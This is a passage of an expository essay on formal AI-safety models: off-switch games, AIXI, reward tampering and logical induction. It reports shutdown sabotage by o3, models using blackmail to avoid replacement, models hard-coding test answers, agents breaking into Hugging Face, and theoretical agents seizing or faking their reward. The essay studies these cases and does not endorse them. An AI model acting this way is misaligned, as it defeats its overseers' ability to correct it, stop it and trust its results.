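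Neth points out that a robot may also misjudge the human's preferences because her answer is misleading. In an example adapted from Russell, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preference. If the answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. Engineers may be able to fix a noisy microphone, but people also lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves. An assistant that ruled this out would be bad at tasks that require understanding human psychology.

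This is consistent with a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which implies that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off on average. Neth explains that a robot that waits does more than gather information, because it also has to accept the human's decision. A robot that only gathered information could hear "stop" and carry on. In the example with a 25% error rate, an action that the human has vetoed still has a 75% chance of being good, so its expected value is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5. In general, acting at once beats waiting exactly when the action would still be worth taking after a veto, so a robot that prefers to act at once would also ignore a veto if it could hear the answer first and then choose.

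### A wrong prior

The human error rate that a robot should tolerate depends on its prior probability that the action is good. At 90%, it waits for a human who errs up to 18% of the time. At 99%, the limit falls to about 2%. Suppose the correct probability is 90%, but the robot believes it is 99%, and the human errs 5% of the time. Waiting is actually worth 8.45 and acting 7, but the robot estimates about 9.4 for waiting and 9.7 for acting, so it acts.

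Neth thinks this defeats the purpose of the game. Designers were supposed to rely on uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right reward function, but the right prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to write down.

A designer could make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this can make the robot less useful. If the robot in the example thought the action equally likely to be good or bad, it would wait for a human who errs up to a third of the time. With a less reliable human, it would switch itself off and forgo an action that is actually worth 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in a model of a designer who builds robots for unknown customers. The robots produce the most value when their uncertainty matches the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduces that value more when they have more actions to choose from.

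*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a new game to study an error in the robot's reward function, which is a deeper error than a wrong number in its prior. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In one game out of ten, a programmer's sign error leads the robot to calculate 2 + 52θ instead. This faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice. In half of these games, or 5% of all games, θ is 1 and the human loses 50. Even if she got the maximum of 2 in every other game, she would lose on average.

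Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to follow it, because the faulty robot has no incentive to. If the designers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that takes the risky one. She gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But the danger returns if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the command works. Carey also considers giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. This works if avoiding the command slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain.

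A shutdown button is for cases where the designers have made a mistake, so Carey argues for shutdown guarantees that depend on one small, verified piece of code rather than on a correct prior. *The shutdown problem* proposes incomplete preferences as another way to try to ensure shutdown without first giving an agent exactly the right goals.

### A robot that learns

The original game lasts one round, so the robot has no chance to become more certain about what the human values. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a version in which the human gives an order in every round, and the robot uses all her orders so far to estimate what she values before it decides whether to obey. They prove that the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she is not, a robot with the right model obeys less as it learns, and eventually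 follows only the orders that are best for her.

In the numerical example, the robot's incentive to wait can disappear after a single approval. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 7.9 and acting 7, so the robot waits. If she approves, the probability that the action is good rises from 90% to about 98.8%. When the same choice comes up again, acting is worth about 9.6 and waiting about 8.9, so the robot acts without asking. The uncertainty in the story is therefore temporary, since each answer the human gives can reduce it.

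This is harmless if the robot has learned correctly. Milli and colleagues argue that a robot that sometimes disobeys can serve its owner better than one that never does. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. But in their simulations, robots whose models leave out some of the features the human cares about obey less than they should, and can do worse than robots that follow every order. A robot vacuum cleaner whose model doesn't include noise might dismiss an order to stop at midnight as a human error. Including irrelevant features is a safer error, because the robot then obeys more than necessary and still learns to do well.

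Milli and colleagues propose a trial period as a partial remedy. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks whether they fit its model. If they often don't, it keeps obeying. In their simulations, this improves the results of robots whose models lack features and does not worsen the results of the others in the long run.

Information about what people want can also come from sources other than people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could learn about U from such a source, it might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

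### Private information

In the original game, the robot knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't know. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption by giving each player a private observation. In one of their examples, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is written for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

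| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to let the code run on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No pair of policies does better. The assistant therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and she and the assistant want the same thing.

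The original result survives when the assistant's observation adds nothing to the person's, because the assistant can then always wait without loss. If her observation adds nothing to the assistant's, it never needs to wait. Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the assistant wait less. Garber and colleagues construct a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the person sees only the first digit, the best assistant always waits, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the best assistant waits for only one of the two types of code, and the payoff rises to 4/3. She can infer something about what the assistant has seen from whether it waits, and better information on her side can change which signal is most useful.

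Letting the assistant send messages has similarly mixed effects. If it can report everything it has observed, it can always wait. But Garber and colleagues show that when the set of messages is limited, adding one more can turn an assistant that always waits into one that hardly ever does.

Bypassing the person in these examples is good for her, so nothing has gone wrong by the game's own measure. But she can't tell from the outside whether the assistant has acted on better information or on a bad prior. Garber and colleagues don't model bad priors, since they assume that both players know how the game works. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), in which the human sends messages and the robot receives them, also treats the game's parameters as common knowledge. Neither model therefore covers the programmer's error in Carey's model.

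Garber and colleagues also keep the original game's assumption that asking does not reduce the payoff. They note that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main results need this assumption. In the first numerical example, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 7, so even with a perfect human, the robot should ask only if asking reduces the payoff by less than 2. If the bad case has a probability of 1%, the reduction must be less than 0.2.

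### When information is unwelcome

Neth also relaxes the assumptions about how the robot makes decisions, replacing the rule that makes information valuable. Some decision theories allow an agent to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an agent may avoid evidence because it might be misleading. Agents that can't assign exact probabilities may also avoid information. Designers might have good reasons to build either type, since many people are cautious in the same ways and may want their machines to be too.

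Good's theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs by the standard Bayesian rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine would at best approximate it, and a sufficiently advanced machine would probably realise that its updating could go wrong. Neth has shown elsewhere that for any such doubt, however small, there is some situation where an expected-utility maximiser should refuse free information.

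"Some situation" may be a rare one, but Neth replies that a single exception could have irreversible consequences, citing Russell's example of a plan that stops climate change but turns the sky permanently orange. He adds that nobody has shown the exceptions to be rare. He presents the problem as a dilemma: the strong assumptions that yield interesting guarantees may not apply to real machines, while weak assumptions apply widely but guarantee little. This is a fair objection to a claim of proof, but a weaker one against a designer who wants a strong tendency to wait and would combine it with other safeguards.

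### Language models and shutdown instructions

In 2025 Palisade Research reported experiments in which language models worked through a series of maths problems. Partway through, they received a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's model o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could finish the task. It sometimes did so even when its instructions included a warning about the notice and an order to comply.

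Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the same environment in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. The team read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team made clear in the instructions that shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting, as did o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model. The models also complied when the instructions asked them to shut down only after finishing the task. The team does not rule out self-preservation, but thinks this environment has too many confounding factors to be good evidence of it.

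One reader of the analysis objected that the original instructions weren't very ambiguous, since a student who has agreed to let someone take their pen wouldn't normally hide it. A member of the team answered that an escape room is a better comparison, because Gemini often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle. Another reader argued that the models recognise that avoiding shutdown would help with their task, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. On this view, the models still have a reason to resist shutdown under the clearer wording, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut.

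The dispute is partly about what counts as self-preservation. A team member distinguished between resisting shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task and having a general tendency to resist, and thought the experiments gave evidence only of the first. The critic thought the distinction hardly mattered, because almost any task gives a model the same reason to resist. The team member thought it mattered a great deal, because if a model takes its goals from its instructions, developers can also use the instructions to limit those goals.

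DeepMind's explanation is hard to square with the usual story about the off-switch game, in which a robot defers because it is unsure what the human wants. If the explanation is right, the models were unsure what their users wanted but did not defer. The robot in the game treats the human's use of the switch as good evidence that its action is bad. A model that thinks the shutdown notice is part of a test has no such evidence, and is closer to Rob when he suspects that Alice's answer is misleading. The comparison is loose, because a language model need not calculate expected utilities, and the experiments didn't measure how reliable the models thought the notice was. The experiments therefore don't test the theorem, but they suggest that unclear instructions are a poor substitute for the kind of uncertainty it requires.

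One commenter cited a study by Anthropic in which most models still used blackmail to avoid replacement when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would pursue the same aims. Anthropic suspected a mix of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. Another commenter proposed giving a model its goal through further training instead of instructions. A member of the DeepMind team expected the model to resist shutdown more strongly in that case. Conflicting instructions could not explain that resistance, because the goal would not come from an instruction.

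## AIXI: unlimited computation and an agent outside its world

AIXI, the universal learner that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, starts with a prior over every environment that a computer program could produce, whereas the robot in the off-switch game starts with a prior over one number, the value of a single action. Hutter wanted a definition of ideal intelligent behaviour that assumes almost nothing about the world, and he was willing to ignore how much computation it would need. The two stories people tell about AIXI are that it is the most intelligent agent possible and that an agent like it would seize control of its reward signal.

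### The equation

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles numbered from 1 to m, where m is its lifetime. In each cycle it takes an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule for choosing the action in cycle k as a single equation. With the weights of the programs collected in a factor W, it reads:

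a_k := arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] × W

Here W is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over every program q that, given the actions a_1…a_m, outputs exactly the observations and rewards in question from cycle 1 to cycle m.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left, starting with W. The programs run on a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program q stands for a possible environment, because it takes AIXI's actions as input and produces observations and rewards as output. W counts only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has experienced and then produce the future under consideration. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count for more.

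The square bracket contains the total reward from now until cycle m, the end of AIXI's life. AIXI plans up to that cycle using the alternating sums and maxima to the left of the bracket. Each sum averages over what the environment might do next, and each "max" picks the best action in response. AIXI then takes the first action of the best plan.

Suppose AIXI has two buttons and one cycle left, and only three programs fit its experience. A 3-bit program gives a reward of 1 for the left button and nothing for the right. The other two, of 4 and 5 bits, give 1 for the right button and nothing for the left. The left button scores 2⁻³ = 0.125 and the right one 2⁻⁴ + 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.094, so AIXI presses left. If it had another cycle and the left button gave no reward, AIXI would discard the 3-bit program and press right. AIXI learns only by discarding programs that its experience contradicts.

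### The most intelligent agent

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter says there are strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Shane Legg and Hutter later defined a measure of intelligence to match. An agent's score is its expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with weights like those in the equation. AIXI gets the highest score because it maximises exactly this average. Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

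Hutter acknowledges how little AIXI knows at the start. In 2012 he imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain and remarked that without a teacher it "would simply run out of battery". The story therefore depends on how quickly AIXI learns, which depends on the weights.

The weights in turn depend on U, because a program's length varies with the language it is written in. In another language, the program that favours the left button might be 5 bits long and one of its rivals only 3. AIXI takes its weights from Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting sequences, and for pure prediction the choice of U hardly matters. On a computable sequence, the number of errors this method makes has a bound proportional to the length of the shortest program for the sequence, and changing U changes that length by at most a constant.

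Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such protection. For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", they construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow it. This prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as AIXI keeps to the policy. After the first departure, AIXI enters what they call "hell", where the reward is always 0.

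The discounted total reward can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with ε a small number. In the proof, the environment with the threat has a weight of 1/(1 + ε), and the ordinary mixture of all environments has a weight of ε/(1 + ε). As long as AIXI follows the policy, both produce the same observations and rewards, so the weights don't change. With ε = 0.01, AIXI values a departure at no more than 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if departing would actually earn the maximum reward. It therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it.

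This prior is still "universal" by the usual definition, since it gives every computable environment some weight. The change of language can look small, because with ε = 0.01 any program for the original machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run on the new one.

The result undermines the claim about intelligence in two ways. If intelligence is measured with a suitably chosen prior, "do nothing" is almost the most intelligent policy. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can also score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses the original prior. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI get only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

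Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. If two policies ever choose different actions, some computable environment gives the first a reward of 1 at every step from then on and the second a reward of 0. So no other policy can do at least as well as the first in every environment and better in at least one.

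Nobody has defined a natural choice of U, so a defender of AIXI cannot yet use one to rule out these priors as perverse. Leike and Hutter do agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive a natural choice from the length of the programs that universal machines need to simulate each other, but found that the probability distribution he needed does not exist. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. AIXI with a given prior is still best by the measure built from that prior, but this is almost as uninformative as Shah's result that every policy maximises some utility function.

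AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, and it stays wrong only about actions it never tries. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp therefore adds exploration, and its average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whatever U is. But it has to take actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap, because even the optimal policy gets little reward once the agent is stuck there.

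The problem affects Bayesian reinforcement learners generally, not just AIXI, as Leike and Hutter note. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the proof to sets of environments that do not contain the agent's own mixture.

### Limits on computation

Hutter's first attempt to relax the assumption of unlimited computation was AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl considers only the programs that provably never overestimate, and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Hutter shows that AIXItl is more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits, under an ordering based on such estimates.

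AIXItl itself does not stay within these limits, because it needs about t × 2^l steps per cycle. If l is 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text) and t is a million, each cycle takes roughly 10^36 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps per second would take about 40 billion years to choose one action. Ben Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) calls AIXItl "completely infeasible to implement in practice", but useful for thinking about practical algorithms.

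Joel Veness and colleagues went further in 2011 with MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces both of the computationally demanding parts of the equation. It averages over models that predict the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits, rather than over all programs. Even with a limit of five bits, there are 458,330 ways to choose which preceding bits matter in which circumstances, but a technique from data compression computes the average without evaluating each one. The agent also samples possible futures and looks more closely at the promising ones, rather than planning exhaustively. It learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

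Hutter regards MC-AIXI-CTW as a practical breakthrough that answers the criticism that his theory is only a theory. It shows that an agent can learn several quite different games by combining a weighted mixture of models with planning. However, the theorems about AIXI concern all computable environments, and MC-AIXI-CTW cannot represent an environment in which the next observation depends on events long before its window of recent bits. Its success is evidence that AIXI's ingredients work, but not that AIXI is the most intelligent agent.

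### Putting the agent inside its world

AIXI's other main idealisation is that the agent sits outside its environment, and faster computers would not remove it. In Hutter's 2003 set-up, the agent and the environment are two machines that exchange symbols, and neither has access to the other's working memory. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy.

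A real machine has no such protection, and Demski and Garrabrant explain why the equation fails without it. AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world with AIXI in it. The problem already arises with two agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if one AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment may lie outside the set that the first one considers. Bayesian learning works by ruling out false hypotheses until the true one dominates, which cannot happen if the true one is not in the set.

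Each later "max" in the equation also assumes that AIXI will still be there to choose the best action. A robot running AIXI might consider opening its own casing and rewiring its processor. Its hypotheses can describe what its sensors would report afterwards, but none can describe the damaged processor choosing its later actions.

Finally, "arg max" compares what would happen under each action, but the action of an agent inside the world is itself a fact about the world. If the agent can predict that it won't take action A, it assigns A a probability of 0, and the usual formula for the expected utility of A divides 0 by 0.

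Demski and Garrabrant illustrate a related failure with an agent that can take either $5 or $10. The agent looks for proofs about what each choice yields, then takes the sum it has proved to be better. Suppose it proves that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. It then takes the $5, which makes "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove this can also prove the statement itself. The agent goes wrong only if it searches long enough to find the proof, so extra computing power makes the problem worse.

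Theorists have rebuilt AIXI in several ways to deal with these problems. The most direct version, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, treats actions and observations as one long sequence and predicts both with Solomonoff's method, so the agent's actions become part of the world it is trying to explain. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail even in an environment that simply repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the agent never reliably learns the pattern.

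Joint AIXI might still avoid this failure, because the proof uses action sequences chosen to cause it, and the agent might never produce them. Solomonoff's probabilities add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, it eventually learns every deterministic environment, but whether it also learns random ones is an open problem.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a more thorough repair based on "reflective oracles". An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, such as whether a program is more likely than not to output 1. Because the programs can also consult the oracle, a program could ask about its own output and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random in such cases, so that the program outputs 1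 exactly half the time and neither answer is wrong.

With this device, AIXI can consider worlds that contain agents like itself, because agents and worlds now have the same computational power. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach, partly because an algorithm can approximate a suitable oracle better and better as it runs. But the agent still has unlimited computation, and they find it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

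Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues published in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its own future behaviour and looks for the best action one step ahead, instead of planning all its future actions. This approach assumes that an optimal policy is among those the agent considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends self-prediction into a theory of several agents that model one another, and its universal version still starts from Solomonoff's weights over all programs.

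In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring relaxed the idealisations further than anyone else. In their most extreme model, the agent is a group of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence. The more useful theories in this section all keep some idealisation that no physical machine satisfies.

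### Seizing the reward

An agent outside the world can still interfere with its reward, because the reward reaches it through the world. The equation doesn't distinguish a reward that a teacher gives for good work from the same number produced by tampering. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* treats it as settled that AIXI would end up tampering, and refers to its "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". Hutter was less sure in 2012. He thought AIXI might manipulate or threaten its teacher but probably wouldn't hack its own reward system as a drug addict does, because this would lead to death and so to little reward in the long run.

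Hutter's answer assumes that death is bad for AIXI, but whether it is depends on the range of rewards. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can sum to less than 1, and one can interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that death is then equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome if rewards range from 0 to 1, but the best if they range from −1 to 0.

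For example, suppose a safe plan yields a reward of 0.5 per cycle for ten cycles, while a risky one yields 0.6 per cycle but has an even chance of killing the agent at the start. The safe plan is worth 5 and the risky one 3. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes these values to −5 and −2, respectively. An ordinary reinforcement learner would behave the same after this shift, but AIXI switches from avoiding death to seeking it. Leike and Hutter call the missing probability "primarily a technical trick", so a story about AIXI's will to live may depend on a mathematical convenience.

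Ring and Orseau argue that AIXI would deceive itself if given a "delusion box", a device that lets it alter what it observes, including its reward. Hibbard (2012) summarises their reasoning in *Model-based Utility Functions*, noting that their arguments are not complete proofs. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists and works. Using the box is worth at least P per cycle, because a working box gives the maximum reward of 1. If the agent can earn at most r per cycle without using the box in a world where it exists, then not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). With r = 0.8, the agent should use the box once P exceeds 5/6. Ring and Orseau expect exploration to raise P to that level.

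Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give a more general argument, based on what an agent can learn from its rewards. Suppose a camera rates the tidiness of a room, and a cleaning robot receives the rating as its reward. The robot's experience fits the hypothesis that its goal is a tidy room and the hypothesis that its goal is a high rating equally well. The robot can test the second hypothesis by holding a photograph of a tidy room in front of the camera.

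Suppose the robot has 1,000 steps left, normally earns 0.8 per step, and gives the second hypothesis a probability of only 10%. If the hypothesis is false, the robot wastes a step on the test and loses 0.8. If it is true, the robot can earn 1 per step instead of 0.8, a gain of 200 over the remaining steps. The expected gain is 0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 0.8, or about 19, so the test is well worth making. With only ten steps left, the expected gain falls to 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.52, and the robot should keep cleaning. Cohen and his co-authors therefore discuss a short planning horizon as one remedy.

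Their argument needs several assumptions, which in outline are:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of experiments rationally.
- It has no strong initial bias towards the goal that its designers intended.
- The experiment that separates the two hypotheses is cheap.
- If the agent has a rich enough range of actions, some way to intervene in its reward probably exists.
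- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the popular version of the argument in The Conversation, claims that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". Like the story about power-seeking, this version adds a contest between the agent and people. The equation includes no people and no contest, so both have to come from the last two assumptions.

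The assumption about bias matters most for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that it can fail. Under the dogmatic prior for a computable policy that does its job and never touches the camera, AIXI expects hell if it deviates, so it follows the policy as long as its work earns it more than ε. The claim that AIXI would seize its reward therefore doesn't hold for every universal prior, and neither does the claim that AIXI is supremely intelligent. But this doesn't help a designer much, because a designer who had the right policy to write into the prior wouldn't need AIXI to do the job.

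In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) try to design an agent with no incentive to intervene in the outside world to increase its reward. The agent learns from a human mentor, whom it consults less and less, and eventually collects reward at least as well as the mentor. Under a formal assumption that they test empirically, it also comes to believe, correctly, that intervening in the outside world won't affect its reward. This shows that the incentive is avoidable in principle, but the agent is computationally intractable, so whether a practical system can avoid it remains open.

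### Goals about the world

Hibbard proposes an agent that first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and then calculates utility from the state of the world according to that model. This replaces rewarding the agent for what it observes. He compares it with his concern for his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are rather than about what he sees.

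For the cleaning robot, the rule assigns a utility of 1 to a tidy room and 0 to an untidy one. Suppose that if the robot cleans, its model puts the probability of a tidy room at 95%. If it holds up the photograph instead, the model accounts for this and the probability stays at, say, 30%. Cleaning therefore has the higher expected utility, even though the photograph would look better to the robot.

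Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. He also acknowledges that the designer has to define utility before the agent has learned its model. The definition must therefore describe things such as people or rooms in a way that the agent can later match to parts of the model. This requires assumptions about the environment, and if nothing in the model fits the description, the agent has no usable goal.

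A goal that fits an agent's model of the world may stop fitting when the agent replaces that model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers this problem. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic objects, its goal may no longer be well defined. AIXI never faces this problem because its goal refers only to a number it receives.

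De Blanc suggests translating the goal by finding the closest match between the states of the two models. In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that the corridor has five. He looks for a mapping that lets each model predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. In the best result, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, and the new middle position corresponds about equally to the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still heads for the right-hand end, as one would hope.

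This example is easy because the agent can see when it has reached an end. If the original goal had been the third position of four, the same mapping would give the fourth of the five positions a utility of 1 and the third a utility of about a half. The agent would go to the fourth, which is still next to the right-hand end but no longer third from the left. The mathematics can't determine which of these two properties the designer cared about. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

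### Reward in training

AIXI seeks reward by definition. Turner's objection that a trained network need not do so goes back to the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In AIXI's equation, reward is the quantity that the agent maximises when it chooses an action. In a basic policy-gradient method, a common way to train networks, reward appears in the rule for changing the network afterwards:

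change in θ = α × r × ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, α is a small step size, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time, and a larger reward has a larger effect. In Turner's example, rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever computations led it to recognise and seek rubbish.

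The difference shows up with actions the agent has never tried. AIXI can infer from its hypotheses that covering the camera would bring a high reward, and then cover it. The update rule can't directly reinforce covering the camera until the network has done it at least once, perhaps by accident. AIXI's equation therefore describes such a network poorly unless training happens to produce something that plans for reward.

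In a note added to *Reward is not the optimization target* in 2023, Turner restricts the objection to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply by the writer Gwern that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle which ones. A system that plans by predicting its rewards resembles AIXI much more closely.

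Since then, researchers have seen many examples of reward hacking in language models, but the term covers two kinds of behaviour. A model may find an unintended way to score well on its task, or it may pursue the reward signal for its own sake. In 2025, language models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated when they wrote programs. A typical trick is to write the expected test answers into the program, so that it passes the tests without solving the problem. This is the first kind of behaviour, and Turner's argument doesn't rule it out, because training reinforces any trick that has scored well.

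Evidence of the second kind is scarcer. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained Claude models on a series of increasingly serious forms of cheating and then gave them the chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models did so in far fewer than 1% of trials. This fits Turner's view, though a model might also leave its reward function alone because it has learned that tampering is wrong or didn't notice the opportunity.

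Turner nevertheless considers direct pursuit of reward more likely now than in 2022. Language models learn about reward from text during pretraining, so reinforcement learning can reinforce thoughts about it from the start. That text also includes many stories in which clever machines crave reward, and the models may come to imitate those machines.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face are harder to classify. An agent that valued its score for its own sake would want to know how the scorer worked, but so would one that wanted to complete the task and was unsure what counted as success. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to make the agent choose between a high score on an unfinished task and a finished task with no score. Turner proposes essentially the same test, and counts an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses the score across many different tasks.

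## Reasoners that do not know all of logic

AIXI works out what every program it considers would do, so it never has to guess how a calculation will end. Resource-bounded versions limit this computation, but *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) calls such models "somewhat ad-hoc". A more principled theory would have to cover what a reasoner should believe about a calculation it hasn't finished.

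### Certainty about every theorem

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to be unsure what a known program will output. Someone may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss they didn't see. Or they may know the input but not have had time to work out the result. Thinking harder helps only in the second case, which is an example of logical uncertainty.

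Standard probability theory does not allow logical uncertainty. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is a 7". If B is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, so A implies B, and the laws of probability require P(B) to be at least as high as P(A). A Bayesian reasoner must therefore be as sure of B as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the reasoner must be equally sure of that. Either way, it must assign probability 0 or 1 to a claim about a digit that nobody has computed. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

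The usual defence of the probability laws has the same requirement. It uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. If someone prices a bet on B at ten cents, and a bookmaker has worked out that the digit is a 3, the bookmaker can sell them a ticket that cannot win. To avoid every such loss, a reasoner has to know every logical fact that any bookmaker might know.

Logicians who study knowledge have a similar problem, because in their standard models an agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four remedies, including one that lets agents consider impossible worlds, and discusses how to choose a remedy for a given application.

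Ian Hacking and Paul Christiano, among others, suggested enforcing the rule P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. But this leaves open which probabilities the reasoner should have before the proof. It could give the digit of pi a 99% chance of being a 7 for no reason. Until it runs a program, it could also be certain both that the program will output 0 and that it will output 1. The relaxed model rules out almost nothing, so theorists have to rebuild it around things that an omniscient reasoner never needed, such as proofs and time.

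### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and his co-authors, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rebuilt the model as a market. It has four parts:

1. A slow process of deduction publishes theorems day by day. On day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
2. The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents represents a belief of 75%.
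3. Traders are programs that decide how many shares to buy or sell at the reasoner's prices. On day n, a trader's computing time must stay below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³.
4. Each day, one can value a trader's holdings in every way that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader "exploits" the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed limit but rise without any limit.

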